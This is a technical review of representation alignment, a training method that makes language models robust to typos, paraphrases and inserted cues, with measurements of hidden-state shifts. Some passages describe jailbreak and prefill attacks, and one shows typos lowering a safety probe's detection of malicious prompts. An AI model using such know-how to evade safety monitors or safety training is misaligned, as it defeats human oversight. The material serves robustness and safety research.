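# Representation alignment for making language models robust to perturbed inputs

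## Perturbed inputs, hidden states and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions, classify documents and write code. Its answers depend more on the exact form of the input than a human reader's would. A typo, a synonym or a remark added to the question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Representation alignment is a training method for reducing this sensitivity. It changes the model so that the numbers it computes internally for an altered input move close to those it computes for the original. This differs from "alignment" in AI safety, which usually means giving an AI system good values, and from the research often called "representational alignment", which measures how similarly two different networks, or a network and a brain, encode the same things.

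Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, illustrate the problem with an instruction for judging the tone of a text. The clean version is:

> Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative':

DeepWordBug, a program that alters single characters, produces:

> Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative':

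TextFooler, which swaps whole words for near-synonyms, produces:

> Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative':

A person could follow any of these instructions. Agrawal and colleagues gave such instructions to two open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and Google's Flan-T5 Large, on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a film review is positive. With clean instructions, the models averaged 80.1% accuracy. Relative to that clean accuracy, the character edits reduced accuracy by 7.7% on average, and the word swaps by 17.4%.

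In the set-up of Agrawal and colleagues, both programs choose their edits by search. The search tries permitted edits on the instruction, keeps the one that lowers accuracy most, and repeats from the result for a fixed number of trials. It leaves common words such as "the" and the labels "positive" and "negative" unchanged. The drops in accuracy therefore estimate the damage a deliberate attacker could do, and careless typing should do less. Because one instruction serves every item in a dataset, a single bad edit can affect the answers to all of them.

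### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the edit remove no information needed to reach that answer. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the paper's edits, and 99.8% of the judged cases met both conditions.

The four basic typing errors are replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserting an extra letter, omitting a letter, and swapping two adjacent letters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, generate all four with a program that follows each language's keyboard layout. The program doesn't alter numbers, which matters because a typo that turns 41 into 14 changes the question. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations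 Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, do allow typos in numbers. On grade-school arithmetic, their four open models went from right to wrong on 77% of the problems in which a swap of letters or digits had changed a number, compared with 33% of the others. Some of the accuracy loss they report on arithmetic therefore comes from changes to the questions themselves.

Word substitution, as in TextFooler, replaces individual words and keeps the sentence structure. Paraphrase rewords the whole sentence. Researchers often have another language model write the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that these are easier to handle than human rewording because the paraphrasing model standardises the language. Format changes keep the words but alter their presentation, for example by adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, or by reordering the answer options.

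Text added to a prompt can be irrelevant, or it can push the model towards a wrong answer, as a user's mistaken opinion does. A wrapped prompt is a clean prompt with such an opinion or a role-play frame around it, where the addition should not change the response. These cases are less clear-cut than typos because a user's suggestion is often informative, and a model that ignored every suggestion would be a poor assistant.

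The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) covers a broader sense of robustness that also includes performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, resistance to deliberate attack and fairness. Representation alignment addresses the narrower case in which a perturbed input has a clean version that calls for the same answer.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A misspelt word tends to break into more and rarer fragments than the correct one. In one arithmetic problem from Zhu and colleagues, typos raised the token count from 48 to 63.

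For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer computes an update for a token from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to what is already there:

vector after layer = vector before layer + layer's update

The residual stream is the vector at each token's position that the layers update in turn. Its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state, also called its representation or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A perturbation can change the answer only by changing these hidden states.

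A model's weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine each layer's updates. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The ordinary loss is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token.

Changing all the weights takes a lot of computing resources and makes it hard to get the original model back. A low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter avoids both problems. It keeps a large weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and training changes only B and A. One such W in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. At rank 64, the width that Agrawal and colleagues chose, B and A together have about half a million. Leaving out the product restores the original model exactly, so the same network can process one input with the adapter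 on and the next with it off.

### Measuring robustness

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly when they contain no typos. With typos added, it gets 20 of those 80 wrong and happens to get 6 of the other 20 right, for a total of 66 correct. The usual robustness measures give quite different results for this outcome.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop rate (PDR) | 1 − 66/80 | 0.175 |
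| Worst-case accuracy, counted per question | (80 − 20)/100 | 60% |
| Agreement across phrasings | (60 + 14)/100 | 74% |
| Attack success rate | 20/80 | 25% |

Performance drop rate (PDR) is one minus the ratio of accuracy on perturbed prompts to accuracy on clean prompts, so lower is better. Because it is a ratio, it depends on clean accuracy as well as on the number of points lost. A model that falls from 80% to 66% has a PDR of 0.175, while the same 14-point loss from 40% gives 0.35. A model that falls from 80% to 50%, which is chance on a two-answer task, scores only 0.375. A training method can also lower PDR by harming clean accuracy. A model with 70% clean and 63% perturbed accuracy has a PDR of 0.10, although it does worse on both than the model that falls from 80% to 66%. Agrawal and colleagues guard against this by reporting clean accuracy for every method they compare, and all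 the methods stay within about one point of the untreated models.

Worst-case accuracy can be defined loosely or strictly. Romanou and colleagues use the loose version, which is the score under the single change that lowers a model's accuracy most over a whole benchmark (66% in the example). The strict version counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every phrasing. The two scores can differ widely because different phrasings cause errors on different questions. Work reviewed in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) found that even strong open models performed much worse under the worst prompt, and that there was little pattern to which prompt was worst.

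Agreement is the share of questions that receive the same answer in their clean and perturbed versions. Measuring it requires a baseline but no answer key. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura et al., 2026) reports that 7.5% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect when the same open models received identical clean questions twice, because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. An effect of that size in a perturbation test may be only noise.

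Attack success rate is the share of questions the model first got right that it gets wrong after the perturbation. It is never below PDR because it doesn't subtract the questions that go from wrong to right. In work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, the term means the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

Of two models with 80% accuracy, one might answer the same 80% of questions correctly under every phrasing, while the other might answer every question correctly under 80% of phrasings. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance in correctness into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to phrasing. The phrasing share is zero for the first model and 100% for the second. It was roughly half for most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They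 ran each prompt once, so these shares also include run-to-run noise.

### How fragile recent models are

As models have grown, their sensitivity to format and wording has shrunk the most. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), larger models within each series were less sensitive to the prompt template. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models were 97–99% accurate on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, whether they were given no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), lower-casing did not measurably harm the stronger open models, and stripping punctuation did almost no harm.

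Typos are a more persistent problem, and the comparison by Romanou and colleagues shows this contrast within one experiment. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits (typos, spacing) | Padding characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
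| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Padding lowers the commercial models' performance by a small fraction of the drop it causes in Llama 3.1 8B, while the word-level results barely differ between models. GPT-5's paraphrase result differs from the other models', possibly because of its reasoning setting.

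In other tests, larger models were sometimes more robust to typos, but not reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested models on text with errors in 10% of words. On average, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models lost 9.9% of its clean performance and the largest lost 3.7%, while the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7%. The loss also varied greatly by language, and across all sizes Qwen3 lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors in the letters that make up a Korean syllable block still hurt Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-weight Qwen3. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), larger models also lost less accuracy on French texts, but the quality of their probability estimates did not reliably degrade less. Among the small open models in *LANTERN* (2026),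 robustness depended on the model and the dataset. On one reasoning benchmark, typos hurt the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 the most, while the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 improved slightly.

Noise intensity explains part of the spread. Hu and colleagues, who left numbers unperturbed, found that accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error and then fell steeply, by more than 30 points on arithmetic once every word had one. Realistic typing errors reduced the accuracy of their five open models by about 3% on average, compared with nearly 10% for dictated and machine-tidied speech. Zhu and colleagues report larger losses with one word in ten misspelt. Wrong-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% over four benchmarks, a PDR of 0.10, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 69.6% to 55.0%, a PDR of 0.21.

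Studies disagree on whether reasoning before answering helps. Hu and colleagues found that it recovers nearly all the accuracy that open models lose to typing errors. Romanou and colleagues found that it reduces Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning on, falling from 90.5% to 75.8%. Typos in numbers cannot fully explain this, since the model's largest drop under wrong-key errors, 23 points, came on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage. The GPT-5.4 figures come from only 100 questions per benchmark, so the evidence that both modes lost accuracy is stronger than the evidence of a difference between them.

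Irrelevant text can make a model less likely to answer some questions correctly while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the tenth of questions where the added text hurt most, its chance of a right answer fell by 4 to 12 points depending on the benchmark, after a correction for sampling noise. For Mistral Large 3, this drop reached 53 points.

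Misleading text does the most damage to recent models. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) appended a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 lost between 6% and 16% of its score, GPT-5.5 lost between 16% and 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost up to 47%, with its largest loss on command-line tasks. On most benchmarks, the model that wrote the suggestions could see the correct solution, so the errors were better targeted than those most users would make. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models worked examples of a false scientific rule and found that larger models were no better at resisting it. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 base model, the ability to learn from valid examples rose by 27 points, while the share of answers that followed the facts instead of the false rule fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Of six frontier models,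 only GPT-5.6 Sol followed the facts in more than half of its answers (55%).

### The idea of representation alignment

Representation alignment trains a model to produce nearly the same hidden states for a perturbed input as for the clean one. The model first processes the clean input, and its hidden state at a chosen layer becomes a reference that stays fixed during training. The model then processes the perturbed input, and the loss is the distance between the new hidden state and the reference. Training, usually of a LoRA adapter, reduces this distance. If the later layers receive nearly the same vectors, they should compute nearly the same answer, whatever the task. The loss doesn't use correct answers, so training needs only pairs of clean and perturbed texts. Data augmentation, by contrast, trains on perturbed examples with their correct answers, and self-denoising has a model repair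 the text first.

The design has two older sources. In 1993 Jane Bromley, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories built a "siamese" network to verify signatures. Two copies of one network, with identical weights, each turned a signature into a vector, and training moved the vectors of genuine pairs closer together. Consistency regularisation came later, from image recognition with few labels. It trains a classifier to give the same prediction for two distorted copies of a picture, even an unlabelled one. Jiuding Sun, Chantal Shaib and Byron Wallace applied the approach to rephrased instructions for language models in 2024, and Agrawal and colleagues extended it to character edits and word swaps.

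## What a perturbation does to the model's internal representations

Representation alignment makes sense only if a perturbation moves the model's hidden states and that movement causes the wrong answers. Researchers have measured the movement in many models. There is less evidence that it causes the errors, and most of it comes from one experiment on a small model.

### From a typo to the last layer

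A perturbation first changes the tokens the model receives. Gemma 2's tokenizer keeps "young" as one token but splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The first layer therefore starts from vectors that have little to do with youth, and the later layers have to recover the intended word.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of the network that do this. They gave ten open models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), using only items that the model got right on clean text. They then inserted a random character into the most important word of each definition and looked for neurons, units that output a single number, with a higher output on the misspelt version. A neuron might respond only because the typo splits the word into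 more tokens. To rule that out, the team also ran correctly spelt definitions with the word split into the same number of tokens ("y" and "oung"), and scored each neuron by how much its output on the typo exceeded its output on both correct versions. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

Every model had many typo neurons in its middle layers, which combine information from the whole sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had many in the late ones. Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model cut its accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 87%. Accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. These neurons evidently help with words in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate a separate mechanism for fixing typos.

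Models become better at absorbing such changes during training, although nobody trains them for it directly. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) studied publicly released versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at successive points in training. They gave each version programming problems with either typos inserted or the unchanged text split into different valid tokens ("probable" as "prob" and "able"). They then measured how far the hidden state of the prompt's last token moved from its value for the original prompt. As training went on, this displacement shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The pattern was the same for typos and alternative splits, so part of a typo's effect may come from the unfamiliar division into tokens.

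According to Jain and colleagues, the last layer in their measurements differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, which rescales the vector. The growth at the end may therefore come from the scaling and not from anything further that the network computes about the text. If so, the pattern does not show that the network amplifies the difference after repairing it in the middle layers. However, the model computes its output from the rescaled vector, so a difference that looks small one step earlier can still matter.

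### How far the activations move

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured the movement as an angle because they found that a typo changes a hidden state's direction but leaves its length almost the same. They put wrong-key typos into 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, using only typos that left the word's token count unchanged, and ran the prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. At the altered token, the hidden state turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The angle showed no consistent trend across the four depths they checked in each model, so they saw no sign that later layers repaired the hidden state at that token.

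A typo's effect on the hidden states faded quickly along the text. Ten tokens after the typo, the rotation it caused was less than 15% of its size at the typo. When the typo came ten tokens before the end of the user's message, Llama's hidden state at the end of the message rotated by only 4.7 degrees, compared with an average of 34.6 degrees between two different prompts. An edit at the very end had no later tokens over which its effect could fade, and changing the final question mark to a slash rotated the hidden state by 26.4 degrees. Two typos in the same prompt had 1.6 to 2 times the downstream effect of one.

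These results fit those of Jain and colleagues, who measured only the last token of the prompt. The model may never restore the misspelt word's own vector, but the vectors of later tokens come to depend little on the misspelling. A loss that compares hidden states will therefore be large or tiny depending on which token it uses.

The shift is large enough to mislead a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Developers use probes to flag malicious prompts before the model responds. David and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer hidden state at the end of the user's message. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones. When messages contained about three ordinary slips each, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. Probes that combined hidden states from the whole message lost at most half a point on the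 same edits, so most of the information was still present outside the one position the first probe used. Combining hidden states helped less when typos were spread over every second word. One whole-message probe then lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single-position probe.

The choice of measure also affects how large a disturbance looks. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages, then ran the clean and altered versions through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They scored the difference between the texts each model generated from the two versions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). They also recorded negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the text. The figures below are for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%.

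| Change | Difference in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled order | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Typos change the generated text more than random tokens do, but they raise negative log-likelihood less. The rows also differ in severity, since changing 30% of characters damages almost every word, while changing 30% of words leaves most of them intact.

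Chan and colleagues compared clean and perturbed activations using centred kernel alignment, a score of how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. Character edits and typos gave the lowest similarity, while shuffling gave a comparatively high one. But of the perturbations, only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed. Others, such as typos, change it, so tokens at the same position in the two versions may belong to different words. Chan and colleagues warn that their scores for these perturbations mix this misalignment with real differences in representation.

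The effect depends on which replacement tokens are used as well as how many. HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose damaging tokens, raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.0 at the 30% rate, compared with 8.5 for random tokens at the same positions. It also moved the activations further from the clean ones than the random tokens did.

### Unfamiliar activations

Another way to judge a hidden state is by whether it resembles those that ordinary text produces. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few "features", which are directions from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder learns its dictionary from the model's activations on ordinary text, so a hidden state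 unlike those activations will need more features, be reproduced poorly, or both.

Their cleanest test used a small GPT-2 trained only on simple children's stories without typos. It processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not change the number of tokens. The number of distinct features active in layer 6 rose almost linearly, by nearly 30%, as the share of misspelt words went from none to all. With half the words misspelt, a score combining poor reconstruction with rarely used features rose from 528 to 569.

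They then tested Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing autoencoder for its layer 19, and again found that more typos activated more features. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when one word in twenty contained a typo, a much steeper loss than Hu and colleagues found at low typo rates. The drop was somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU built to exclude questions that may have appeared in training data.

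The study shows that accuracy falls and the feature count rises as typos accumulate, but this is not evidence that the extra features cause the errors. In Llama, misspelt words also produce more tokens, which could by themselves raise the count of distinct features. The character-level model avoids this problem, but it is a toy that can't answer MMLU questions.

Added text seems to have a similar effect. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, appended one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in all seven models, by 7% of its original value in GPT-5-nano and by 36% in Gemma 2 2B. They traced the computation in three small open models with attribution graphs, which map how strongly each internal feature influences the answer. The added word increased the influence of features sensitive to the wording and reduced that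 of features central to the reasoning. The experiment forced the models to answer in a single token, though. When they could answer freely, the accuracy losses were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

### Paraphrases and scrambled sentences

A paraphrase changes most of the tokens and keeps the meaning, while scrambling a sentence keeps the words and destroys most of the meaning. Comparing the two can show whether a layer represents words or meaning. Wu and Khosla (2026) made this comparison in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, using 16 models and 750 sentences. For each model, they computed the distance between the hidden states of every pair of sentences, then correlated one model's distances with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models ranked all the pairs in the same order, from nearest to furthest.

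When both models received intact sentences, the correlation near the last layer averaged 0.47. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when it received scrambled sentences. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the intact ones better than paraphrases did. The paraphrases moved closer to the originals with depth, while the scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle of the network.

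Early layers seem to mostly represent which words are present, while deeper layers seem to depend more on how the words combine. This also fits the near-zero losses that Romanou and colleagues measured for paraphrases in most models. However, the correlations compare two different models, so they don't measure the distance between a sentence and its paraphrase within one model.

Wu and Khosla also tested small edits that change the meaning. Pairing sentences such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. But replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected it. The hidden states were averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, which may blur who did what to whom. Whatever the cause, two inputs can be close on such a measure and still require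 different answers.

### Does distance predict failure?

If distance from the clean activations caused the errors, accuracy should fall more on inputs that move the activations further. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, checked this with instructions. They recruited 36 graduate students to write new instructions for tasks that the models could already do under familiar wordings. For each new instruction, they took the hidden state at the second-to-last layer as the model produced its first output token, and measured its straight-line distance to that of the nearest training instruction. The results below are for the 11-billion-weight Flan-T5. The last three rows come from BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks.

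| Tasks | Average distance | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | −0.5 |
| BIG-bench, yes-or-no | 25.3 | −2.0 |
| BIG-bench, several categories | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| BIG-bench, question answering | 37.9 | −3.4 |

The averages fall in the order the premise predicts, but there are only four of them, and the groups of tasks differ in more than distance. When Sun and colleagues fitted a line to accuracy loss against distance, the relation was weak (p = 0.08). If distance had no bearing on accuracy, a slope at least that steep would appear about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

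The distances are also measured to the nearest training instruction, not to a clean version of the same text, so they measure familiarity. Familiarity clearly affects these models' performance. In another of the paper's tests, they did better with training instructions for the wrong task than with correct instructions they had never seen.

Sun and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 3-billion-weight Flan-T5 after training it to give similar outputs for reworded instructions. On yes-or-no tasks, the average distance fell from 30.1 to 27.9 and accuracy rose by 4.2 points, the largest change in both. On the other tasks, accuracy did not track distance. On tasks with several categories, the distance fell from 26.0 to 24.6 but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. On question answering, the distance rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.0, while accuracy improved by 0.4 points.

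Individual cases can contradict the premise more strongly. David and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of "Crance". The hidden state at the end of the message rotated by 44.2 degrees, more than the average angle between two unrelated prompts, but the model pointed out the probable typo and answered Paris.

A model can become more robust without its hidden states moving closer together. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B to respond to prompts containing a user's mistaken opinion as it had responded to the same prompts without the opinion. The model became less sycophantic, meaning less likely to go along with such opinions, but the distance between its activations on the two versions of the prompt grew during training.

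### Copying clean activations into a perturbed run

Bringing the hidden states together may be enough to correct the answer, even if it isn't the only way. Irpan and colleagues tested this before any training, using activation patching, which overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from another.

They paired each clean multiple-choice question with a wrapped version that promoted a wrong answer, for instance by adding that a maths expert usually picks it. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the clean question and saved the residual stream at every layer and token position. They then ran it on the wrapped question, padded so that the two prompts had the same length, and replaced the activations with the saved ones. They patched only the prompt, so the model generated its response without further intervention.

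On MMLU questions, the untreated model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Patching every layer raised this to 86%, while patching only layer 20 of 26 raised it to 65%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the 14% of failures with every layer patched to ordinary factual mistakes or to the misleading text still influencing the response tokens, which they had not patched.

This experiment is the most direct support for the premise, because changing only the activations changed the answers. But overwriting the whole prompt at every layer comes close to giving the model the clean question, so a large improvement is no surprise. The 86% is best read as an estimate of what perfect alignment would achieve on this task. The experiment doesn't show whether training can bring a model to that state using its own weights, without a saved clean run to copy from.

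The result for layer 20 matters more for the design of the method, because representation alignment often matches hidden states at one chosen layer and relies on the later layers to carry the correction through to the output. Patching only layer 20 closed less than half as much of the gap as patching every layer. A likely reason is that each response token draws on the prompt's activations at every layer, including the 19 layers below the patch, where the misleading cue remains. Irpan and colleagues concluded that enforcing consistency at all layers is better than enforcing it at one, although they tried only one layer in one small model.

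Typos are harder to test with patching, because each clean activation needs a counterpart in the perturbed run and typos often change the token count. For this reason, Chan and colleagues limited their patching of GPT-2 to random tokens and shuffling. Irpan and colleagues avoid the problem because their wrapped prompts repeat the original question word for word. Their result may not carry over to misspellings, which change the affected tokens themselves.

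Suresh and colleagues instead used training to change the model's representations of text with errors inside the words. They paired written passages with speech-recognition transcripts of the same passages, which contained misheard and wrongly split words. They then trained a LoRA adapter in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B to move the layer-19 features of the noisy passages towards the average for the clean ones. Training on 5,000 pairs raised accuracy on questions about noisy passages from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the relative drop in accuracy from clean to noisy passages (PDR) fell only from 0.175 to 0.141. Moving the activations clearly helped the model answer questions, but most of the improvement was not in robustness.

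## Building the pairs and fixing the clean reference

The loss in representation alignment contains no description of the task and no correct answers. The pairs of clean and perturbed text therefore determine which changes the model learns to ignore, and the clean reference determines what it computes instead. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form of such a loss as:

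loss = average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of altering or presenting it, f is whatever the developer wants to keep constant, and d measures the difference in f between the two versions. In representation alignment, τ₁ leaves x unchanged, τ₂ adds the perturbation and f is the hidden state. Training on these pairs teaches the model to disregard the perturbation, whether it is a typo or a user's opinion, even a well-informed one.

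### Where the pairs come from

Attack programs such as TextFooler are an easy source of perturbed text. Agrawal and colleagues trained on AdvMix, which they assembled from published collections of attacked texts. But these programs search for edits that lower accuracy, and changing the meaning is a reliable way to do that. In one example from their paper, the attack changed the instruction "Does the relationship between the given sentences represent entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" to "Can the ratio between the offered penalty be entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" The program replaced "sentences" with "penalty," which matches only its legal sense, and a reader could guess the task only from the three labels.

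Such damage is common. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people correctly labeled 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the attacked versions. Four of the nine attacks caused no significant drop, so the choice of program matters. Filtering helps, but a high rejection rate doesn't show that most edits changed the meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of attacked texts, discarded more than 85% of the examples from most programs, many of them only because they failed to mislead other models.

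Language models can also write paraphrases. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 reword existing instructions, which served as the references. They used 1,000 tasks from one instruction collection and 986 examples from another. Paraphrases need checking too, especially where a small word can change the meaning. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) checked reworded clinical questions with a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, then with a second language model, and finally had a clinical expert audit the result.

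Tran (2026) measured how well different kinds of edit preserve meaning, using a language model to judge 313 pairs of original and edited text. The tool, *perturber*, offers 68 edits. Formatting changes and padding kept the meaning in every judged case. Word-level edits such as typos and synonyms kept it in 74%, and the average over all edits meant to preserve meaning was 67%. The judge was sometimes too strict, since it tended to treat an added persona as a changed message. It could also be too lenient, and accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Romanou and colleagues found far fewer bad edits in their own set, so these rates depend on both the edits and the judge.

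Inserting a cue leaves the clean text intact inside a longer one. Irpan and colleagues, for example, added wrong suggestions to questions. For jailbreaks, they put harmful requests into role-play scenarios, attached text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added biographical facts about Hitler that are harmless individually but together can lead a model to adopt his persona. The clean version was the question without the facts.

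Methods that match internal activations get almost no training signal from some perturbations. Gautam and colleagues found this with prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. A likely reason is that a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. The prompt comes before the attacker's words, so its hidden states are the same in the clean and attacked versions.

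It can also be unclear which cues are irrelevant. In one of Africa and Mani's example pairs, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Africa and Mani used the pair to train models to stop giving reckless financial advice, but a good adviser would take the user's attitude to risk into account. A model that learned to answer both versions alike would ignore part of the question.

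### When the edit changes the right answer

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read drug orders and report how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient should receive tonight. The first order below is the clean reference, and the others are candidates for the perturbed side of a pair.

| Order | Right answer | Answer after perfect alignment with the clean order |
|---|---|---|
| Give 5 mg of warfarin tonight | 5 mg | 5 mg |
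| Giev 5 mg of warfarn tonight | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Do not give 5 mg of warfarin tonight | None | 5 mg |
| Give 50 mg of warfarin tonight | 50 mg, with a warning | 5 mg |

With the misspelt order, training moves the hidden states to where they would have been without the typos, and the later layers produce the right answer. With the other two pairs, the loss falls in the same way, but the later layers receive the vectors of a 5 mg order. The model then reports a dose that the doctor had ruled out, or fails to alert the pharmacist to a tenfold overdose. The training loss doesn't reveal these errors because it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A typo program that can change numbers could produce the last pair by accident.

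Over-invariance is the failure in the last two rows, where a model gives the same answer although the right answer has changed. The size of an edit does not show which pairs have this risk. For example, *Invariant Atoms* (2026) includes the request "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats", and replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" changes the subject of the request with a single word.

Similarity scores are not a safe filter either. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors that lie close together when the meanings are similar. The models scored "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The model that gave 0.96 scored "resection" and its Dutch translation at 0.97, so a cut-off would have to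 fall between 0.96 and 0.97 to reject the negation and keep the translation.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a general version of this problem. They showed that building a distance that always places inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones is as hard as solving the task itself. They also used images of handwritten digits to show what can go wrong with an imperfect distance. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images when the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made changes within that limit that turned one digit into another in the eyes of human judges. Because of its guaranteed stability, the classifier agreed with the judges on only 60%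 of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

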